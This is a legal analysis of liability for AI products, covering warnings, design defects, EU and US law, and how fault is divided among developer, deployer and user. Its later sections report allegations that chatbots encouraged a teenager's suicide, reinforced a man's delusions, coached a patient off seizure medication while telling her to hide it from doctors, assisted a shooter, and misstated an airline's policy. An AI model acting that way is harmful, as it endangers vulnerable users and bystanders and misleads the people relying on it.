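To be adequate, a warning normally has to identify the danger, convey how serious it is, explain how to avoid it and reach the people at risk. The word "experimental" on the medicine chatbot does none of this reliably. A customer might think it means that the chatbot is slow, that some features are missing, or that the company may soon withdraw it. A better warning would state the error and what the parent should do: "This chatbot sometimes gives adult doses for children. Check the packet or ask a pharmacist before giving medicine to a child."

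OpenAI is more specific in its service terms, where it states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This would help OpenAI defend against a claim by a business that had built a diagnostic tool on its model. But a parent who asks the chatbot about a dose has probably not read the terms, and a court might give the restriction little weight if the chatbot answered such questions readily and confidently.

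When another company offers the model to the public, the developer has no direct way to warn most users, so Anthropic's commercial terms require business customers to tell their own users not to rely on the model's factual claims without checking them. If the pharmacy leaves out the warning, Anthropic can point to the contract. Whether that is enough depends on how serious the danger is and whether it was reasonable to expect the pharmacy to pass the warning on.

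A claimant generally must also show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Some American courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but the developer can try to prove otherwise. A mother who had ignored three specific warnings about children's doses would have a weak claim over the lack of a fourth. If she had seen only the word "experimental", she could plausibly argue that nobody had told her what to check.

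### Design defects that a warning does not excuse

Even a perfect warning may not be enough if the developer could reasonably have removed the danger. Under the *Restatement*, a product is defectively designed if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Where a safer design is practical, the maker should adopt it rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place.

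In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Supreme Court of Texas, 1998), Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a slightly larger wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this mistake, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld a finding of design defect, because the maker could have used a stronger bead, the part that grips the wheel, as competitors already did. A stronger bead protects people even when they are careless or in a hurry.

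The pharmacy's chatbot could have a similar safeguard. Before showing an answer, the software could compare any dose with the maximum in a drug database and send the customer to a pharmacist if the dose is too high. If this check costs little and is reliable, a warning that the chatbot "may make mistakes" is a poor excuse for omitting it. The developer would have a better defence if the check would block half of all correct answers, because a safer design has to be reasonable.

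The label could help more in American courts, such as Florida's, that ask whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A developer could argue that nobody expects an experimental chatbot to be fully reliable. That argument works for minor faults but is less convincing for grave ones. People probably expect an experimental chatbot to give some wrong answers about restaurants, but not to encourage a distressed teenager to harm himself.

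### A trial as evidence of care, or of knowledge

In a negligence case, a well-run trial release is good evidence that the developer looked for dangers, limited how many people could be hurt, and followed its own rules for when to stop. If rival companies usually release similar products in stages, a company that released everything at once would look careless by comparison.

Following industry custom is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. Even if every AI company skipped trials on ordinary patients, a court could still decide that a careful company would have run them.

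In *Walters*, the plaintiff argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent because a careful company would not have released a system that makes up false statements about people. The court rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable simply for operating ChatGPT, however much care it took. The plaintiff also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. A later claimant could try to supply that evidence, for example by showing that competitors ran a test that would have found the fault.

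The danger for a developer is that a trial produces knowledge. A classic American formula, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), treats a company as careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but the formula shows why a trial matters.

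Suppose the dose check would cost the pharmacy $2 million. Before the trial, the pharmacy has good reason to think that the chatbot makes one serious error in 10 million conversations, so it expects two errors in 20 million conversations, the number it anticipates. If the average error causes a $50,000 loss, the expected harm is $100,000, and leaving out the check looks reasonable. Then pharmacists find two serious errors in 20,000 conversations. At that rate, 20 million conversations would produce 2,000 errors and $100 million in losses. The product and the cost of the check haven't changed, but leaving out the check is now very hard to defend.

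The sample rollout plan would let the pharmacy proceed after that result. If a patient were then injured, the family's lawyer could show the jury the plan and the pharmacists' findings. The pharmacy would need a recorded reason for accepting the risk, such as evidence that its own staff made the same mistakes more often. A stopping rule therefore protects a company only if its threshold is reasonable.

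Internal messages can be even more damaging. If a diver had followed Bard's advice and drowned, the Google employee's warning about its scuba answers would have been strong evidence that Google could foresee the harm. The concerns OpenAI's testers had about the GPT-4o update were vaguer and would be weaker evidence, but a lawyer could add that the company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy.

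A company can be liable for risks it should have known about as well as those it did know about, which reduces the incentive to avoid testing. Courts generally expect a manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge of its field and to test its product adequately, so a developer that avoided an obvious test could be liable for what the test would have revealed. Ignorance might still help it against a claim for punitive damages, which usually requires something worse than carelessness.

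American evidence law also makes it safer to fix a product after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or that the product was defective. If the chatbot injures someone on Monday and the pharmacy rolls it back on Tuesday, the victim's lawyer cannot present the rollback as an admission of fault. The rule doesn't cover a repair made before the claimant was hurt. If the pharmacy fixed the fault for its test group in March but not for everyone else, a customer injured in April could tell the jury about the repair.

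### Whether a chatbot is a product

Negligence law applies to products and services alike, but in the United States strict product liability generally requires a product. AI companies have argued that a chatbot provides a service, or that its answers are ideas or speech. If a court agrees, an injured person usually has to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence.

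Older cases offer support both for and against treating a medicine chatbot as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as tools, and it suggested that software might also be a product. A medicine chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts, because it expresses information in words but people also use it as a tool for a specific practical task.

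The most important ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. Garcia sued Character Technologies, Google and others. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed.

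Conway held that, for the purposes of the case, the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained, for instance, that the app did not verify users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. She argued that these design choices made the harmful conversations possible. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

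Character.AI first opened to the public as a beta in 2022, but the court's reasoning concerned what the app did rather than its beta label. The app also told users that everything the characters said was made up. That disclaimer might matter to a defamation claim, but it does not address the complaint that a company let a child into conversations designed for adults.

This well-known decision has limited authority. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and other courts do not have to follow her. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI and the suits over the shooting at Florida State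 University raise related questions about ChatGPT, while *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a car.

The distinction between an app's design and its ideas works for age checks but less well for wrong answers. If the medicine chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose, the developer could argue that the answer is information, like the contents of the mushroom encyclopedia. The patient's lawyer could argue that it is the output of defective software that lacked a dose check. The lawyer's description seems better for a tool that produces its own answers, because its maker can test and change how it produces them. American courts have not settled the point.

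Offering a preview for free would probably not by itself exempt a developer from strict liability. The *Restatement* covers companies that distribute products commercially without selling them, which can include giving out free samples. A developer that opens a free chatbot to the public to attract subscribers is doing much the same thing.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the developer's computers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. As under the AI Act, a product can be placed on the market free of charge, as long as the company supplies it commercially. Free, open-source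 software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

Liability is strict, but an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its presentation, its foreseeable uses and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. A preview label is part of the presentation, so it could have some influence. But according to the directive's introduction, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

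The biggest change for hosted AI is that liability can extend to defects that arise after launch. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The revised directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that controls a hosted model could therefore be liable for a fault it introduced six months after launch, or for failing to repair one. Staging is useful because the developer can roll the model back, but that control also extends the developer's responsibility.

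Some defences remain:

- The manufacturer did not place the product on the market or put it into service. This could cover a prototype that never left the laboratory, but not a public preview.
- The defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement.
- The state of scientific and technical knowledge was such that nobody could have discovered the defect, either at launch or while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may exclude this defence.

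The last of these resembles the argument that a preview is for discovering unknown faults, but it is much narrower. It depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company found. If 500 testers missed an error that a standard test would have caught, the defence fails. Complaints or published research could also make a fault discoverable after a chatbot is on the market. The developer would then lose the defence for as long as it kept control of the chatbot and left the fault in place.

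The directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person. If a defective chatbot injured the father in Germany, neither OpenAI's statement that it has no liability for beta services nor Anthropic's $1,000 limit would affect his claim. A court could reduce his compensation if he were partly at fault for the harm. Under the AI Act, the developer also remains liable for any damage caused during a trial that the authorities approved.

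Records from a trial release could become important evidence. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

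Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the pharmacy could not use it to recover its own losses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of data and damage to property, except property used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or injury to reputation, so someone who lost his savings by following an experimental chatbot's investment advice would need another legal basis, as would Walters.

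Software counts as a product, but the directive's introduction says information does not. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A woman who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer might cite this case, but the revised directive expressly names AI systems, and a chatbot generates its advice through software the developer designed. The claimant's argument therefore looks stronger, but the Court of Justice would have to confirm it.

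The starting date may also cause disputes. Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 stay under the older rules, but a substantial modification can count as a new release. A developer that later puts an entirely new model behind the same website would struggle to argue that it was still offering the old product. It is less clear whether smaller weekly updates would count as new releases.

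### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law.

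As introduced, the bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived people's rights or unreasonably limited a developer's liability under the Act. This would protect deployers more than current law does, because it would cover developers' contracts with them as well as consumer terms. The pharmacy might then be able to challenge a clause that capped its recovery at $1,000, or barred it entirely, after a preview injured its customers. A court would still have to decide whether the limit was unreasonable, given that both companies knew the product was unfinished.

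## How fault is divided among developer, deployer and user

Most harm from an AI product has more than one cause. The pharmacy's customer gives her father a dangerous dose because the developer's model produced a wrong answer, the pharmacy showed it to her without checking it, and she did not compare it with the packet. Any one of the three could have prevented the harm by acting differently, so a court dividing responsibility among them has to consider more than who contributed to it.

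### Grounds for responsibility

The most familiar basis for dividing fault is who could have foreseen the harm. A developer that has read 20,000 trial conversations knows far more about a chatbot's mistakes than a customer who has used it twice, so the developer may have been able to predict an accident that surprises the customer.

The cost of prevention is another ground for assigning fault. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the earlier example, a dose check costs $2 million for a chatbot that holds 20 million conversations. If customers instead spent two minutes checking each answer, they would need about 670,000 hours, worth $10 million at $15 an hour, and some would still make mistakes. The pharmacy can therefore prevent the error more cheaply, even if a particular customer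 was careless.

Control matters in dividing fault because people can prevent only what they can influence. The developer can retrain or withdraw a hosted model. The pharmacy writes the chatbot's instructions and decides which questions it may answer. The customer controls only whether her father takes the pill, though that is the last chance to prevent the harm.

Profit is a reason to make a company pay for harm even if it was careful. *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) concerned a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost across its prices, while one injury can ruin the victim. This argument supports strict liability more than blame, because earning money from a product is not a fault.

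In many US states, violating a safety law can establish carelessness by itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. A user's breach of a company's terms of use is weaker evidence of fault, because the company wrote those terms, partly to protect itself.

The grounds for assigning fault often point to different parties, and American juries get no formula for weighing them. Jurors hear the evidence and assign each party a percentage of the fault, so two juries could reasonably divide it differently on the same facts.

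### The moral crumple zone

People tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

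One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and stalled the plane. Years of reliable automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in the middle of a confusing emergency. Blaming the crash on pilot error alone gives the designers no reason to change anything.

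An AI company can make users responsible for catching its product's mistakes by adding one line of text that tells them to check every answer, even if they aren't able to. A parent, for example, may not have the medical knowledge to check a dose. People also find it hard to stay alert for rare failures, and a user who has seen a chatbot be right 200 times has good reason to expect it to be right again.

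Blaming the user is sometimes fair, depending on whether the user knew of the particular danger, had the time and skill to avoid it, and behaved worse than the product's design would lead most people to behave. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations after the other side could not find the cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Lawyers can look up a case quickly, and their profession requires them to do so, so these lawyers were not being blamed for a failure outside their control.

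### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most detailed test so far of how a jury divides fault between a careless user and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using the Autopilot driver-assistance system. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that kind of road and raised his speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

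The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He accepted that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. In three months of owning the car, he had had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

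Tesla also had several opportunities to prevent the accident. Its manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After a strikeout, McGee could put the car into park, shift back into drive and use Autopilot again. Tesla's records showed the misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his access. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound an alert for them or use its emergency brakes. After an earlier fatal crash, US safety investigators had recommended that carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better.

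Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, had alone caused the crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this argument had worked before, in a case where the driver had been drinking. This time Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide, because an injury can have several legal causes. She relied partly on McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

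In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's bill was:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Under Florida law, Tesla does not have to cover the share of about $86 million assigned to McGee, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, so they were not reduced to match Tesla's percentage of fault.

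The split seems defensible. McGee knew the danger and could have avoided it by leaving the phone on the floor, so he was not merely taking the blame for a failure he had little control over. But Tesla had seen him ignore 23 strikeouts and could have imposed a longer lockout with very little downside.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering anything if they were more than 50 per cent responsible for their own injuries. If a driver like McGee were hurt in such a crash today and assigned the same share of the blame, he would receive nothing, even if the car had the same defects.

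### What the beta wording, the warnings and the marketing did

Tesla had labelled Autosteer a beta, and in the order that label appears mainly in the plaintiffs' case. They argued that Tesla had not done enough to warn McGee that Autopilot was still in beta. They also cited an admission by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that customers were providing the data Tesla used to improve the software. A preview label can therefore be used against a company, because it shows that the company considered the product unfinished and raises the question of whether customers understood what that meant.

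The evidence about the label itself was limited. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she had no scientific study or empirical data showing that the beta message or the name "Autopilot" confused users. Bloom allowed the failure-to-warn claim to continue but did not rule that the beta wording was inadequate.

Tesla relied on more specific warnings. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before first using it, and they got a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel each time they engaged it. Tesla also warned in the manual that ignoring the instructions could cause injury or death. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that the manual's warnings appeared unambiguous to Bloom. The plaintiffs complained that people could hardly find them because the manual existed only on the car's screen.

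Tesla said McGee had not read the manual, which mattered because in Florida a person who never read a warning usually cannot blame an accident on its wording. The rule does not apply if the manufacturer's own failing kept the person from reading the warning. An AI company that puts its only specific warning on page 14 of its terms of use should expect users to argue that its placement kept them from reading it.

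Tesla also argued that nobody needs a warning about the danger of driving without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether this was obvious. The main evidence against Tesla on this point was its own marketing. Musk had said that the cars had "superhuman sensors" and that human intervention would soon make them less safe. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Bloom considered it irrelevant that there was no evidence McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, because the question was what an average consumer would find obvious.

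In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, wrongly thought the car could drive itself. That is a lot for a product that can kill bystanders.

According to the defence law firm WSHB, the main questions at trial were whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's public statements justified punitive damages. If that is right, Tesla's statements were very costly, because punitive damages made up 82 per cent of the total. The jury did not have to explain its reasoning, so the exact effect of any one statement is unknown.

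### The appeal

Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune reported. After the verdict, it asked for a new trial or a smaller award, and Judge Bloom denied both requests. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce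 of the United States of America*, filed jointly with insurers and other business groups, also supports reversal.

The plaintiffs responded in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and asked the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending then, so the 67–33 split of fault may be overturned.

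### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the chatbot cases, the user is often the person harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note. No court has established that these allegations are true or that ChatGPT caused his death.

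The parents also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so it could launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before a major Google event. Proof of this would suggest that the company put speed before care, but the parents must also show that proper testing would probably have prevented the death.

A longer version of the same tests might not have helped. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Three more months of single questions would reveal little about that, while a week of simulated long conversations might reveal a good deal. The family's better argument is therefore about the kind of test OpenAI ran, not just how long it took. (The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 came out about two weeks after Adam's death, so it cannot have contributed.)

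OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, saying that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. Its terms required minors to have a parent's permission, and prohibited users from seeking help to harm themselves and from getting around safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, that his difficulties had begun long before he used it, and that other people had not responded to signs of his distress.

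The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including a boy who had used the chatbot the way its makers programmed it to act. He said the company had no explanation for the final hours of the conversation.

OpenAI's evidence about earlier difficulties and referrals to help is relevant to causation, but its argument about the terms is much weaker. A ban on discussing self-harm doesn't stop a distressed teenager from doing so, and OpenAI clearly foresaw such conversations, since it wrote the ban and built safeguards for them. Under product law, makers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, so a 16-year-old's acceptance of the terms is a poor basis for shifting responsibility to him.

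### The other suits over GPT-4o

A San Francisco court now handles *Raine* together with other cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion that led to this discussed eight cases, of which five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 and four included claims of negligence per se. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of a "sycophantic design" and a rushed launch. OpenAI's filings have described ChatGPT as a software-based service, which would help the company resist strict product liability.

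Two suits against OpenAI show how the same conversations can lead to different divisions of fault. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed a suit by Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside the one Adams's estate brought in state court. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

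The estates also differ on fault. If a jury holds Soelberg responsible for his conduct despite his illness, it could reduce what his estate receives. Adams was a bystander who had no part in the conversations. California generally makes each defendant liable for losses such as grief only in proportion to its fault, but lets a victim collect financial losses, such as lost income, in full from any defendant at fault.

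In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer, filed the suit closest to the pharmacy example. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from a seizure drug over about 25 days and told her not to mention it to a doctor. She died in February 2026. Her parents point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit, while users could override the guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed.

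The argument that the harm could easily have been prevented is clever, but the comparison is imperfect because a model that never discussed medicines would also withhold useful information from millions of people. A narrower rule against helping users plan withdrawal from a prescribed seizure drug without a doctor would be easier to defend. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model has since been discontinued. These allegations are unproven too, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court.

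Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk. A state suing over deceptive marketing does not have to divide the blame for a particular death, so blaming one user's misuse may be a less effective defence. None of the private suits had produced a verdict by autumn 2026.

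### The Florida State University suits

A developer's share of fault is hardest to settle when a user deliberately harms someone else. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 the family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court. They allege that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages before the attack and that it helped him with weapons and timing (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed her own suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

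The Chabba family argues in its complaint, quoted in WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026), that the conversations together would have shown "any thinking human" that Ikner was planning to hurt people. A single question can be harmless, since someone who asks when a student union is busiest may just want a quiet lunch. The family claims that ChatGPT either failed to connect the conversations or was never designed to.

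In September, OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also invoked the First Amendment, a defence that a victim's widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

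The argument about factual information is strong if ChatGPT only repeated what any search engine would find, just as a library is not responsible for a burglar who studied its street maps. The argument is much weaker if ChatGPT encouraged the plan, as the family alleges and OpenAI denies. The transcripts should show which account is more accurate.

Foresight is difficult because even a filter that is rarely wrong can flag many innocent people. If 500 million people use a chatbot in a week and a filter wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them as dangerous, human reviewers would have to look at 50,000 innocent people's accounts every week to find the few real threats. A company can still be careless in how it handles accounts it has already identified. OpenAI's staff had flagged the account of the person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, but the company did not alert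 the police, for which Altman apologised. Gold reports that seven families have sued over that attack. On foresight, their case looks stronger than one in which nobody at the company had noticed anything.

Courts often hold that a deliberate crime relieves a negligent defendant of liability, unless the defendant had reason to expect it. If the Florida plaintiffs show that OpenAI had reason to expect the shooting, the gunman's guilt may not reduce what OpenAI owes. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court did not let the negligent defendants reduce their share of the damages by blaming the gunman. Florida changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but that change was not written for chatbots. OpenAI could therefore pay either nothing or nearly all of the damages, whereas Tesla could share liability with a driver who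 was merely careless.

The plaintiffs have since amended their complaints. Mathur-Ashton reported on 25 November 2026 that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Until the court rules, it is unclear whether any of the claims will reach a jury.

### Deployers and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A deployer that puts a chatbot on its own website is usually responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but Air Canada did not give the discount after travel and refused to pay him.

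Air Canada told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. In February 2024 it found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded the passenger, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

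The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. The same reasoning would apply to a pharmacy that displays a wrong dose next to a link to the right leaflet. Moffatt had no special knowledge and had asked the company that made the rule, so there was little reason to assign him any blame.

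The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to divide fault between the airline and a developer because Moffatt sued only the airline. If another company had supplied the chatbot, Air Canada could have tried to recover the money under its contract. It is often sensible for the customer to claim from the business he dealt with, and for the businesses to then settle the rest between themselves.

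### When a deployer becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system, who is usually its developer, more duties than the deployer. A deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. Under Article 25, however, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

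- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies may agree by contract to allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that builds on a general chatbot is most likely to become a provider by accident when it puts the chatbot to a high-risk use. Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose model to draft letters and then uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the firm becomes the provider of the new system. The original developer must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

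Changing the underlying model can have a similar result. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers will come near that threshold, and a pharmacy that writes its own instructions for the chatbot or adds a drug database certainly won't.

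These rules decide who must assess risks and keep records, and the main ones for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation separately. Under it, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a third party's carelessness does not reduce that amount. If the Key Largo crash fell under the directive and a court found Autopilot defective, Tesla would owe the victims their full compensation and would have to seek McGee's share from him.

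### California's AB 316 and SB 813

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the developer, a pharmacy that adapts the developer's model, and a doctor who relies on the result.

AB 316 ensures only that fault is divided among people and companies, with no share assigned to the software. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could therefore still raise Adam Raine's alleged misuse as a defense.

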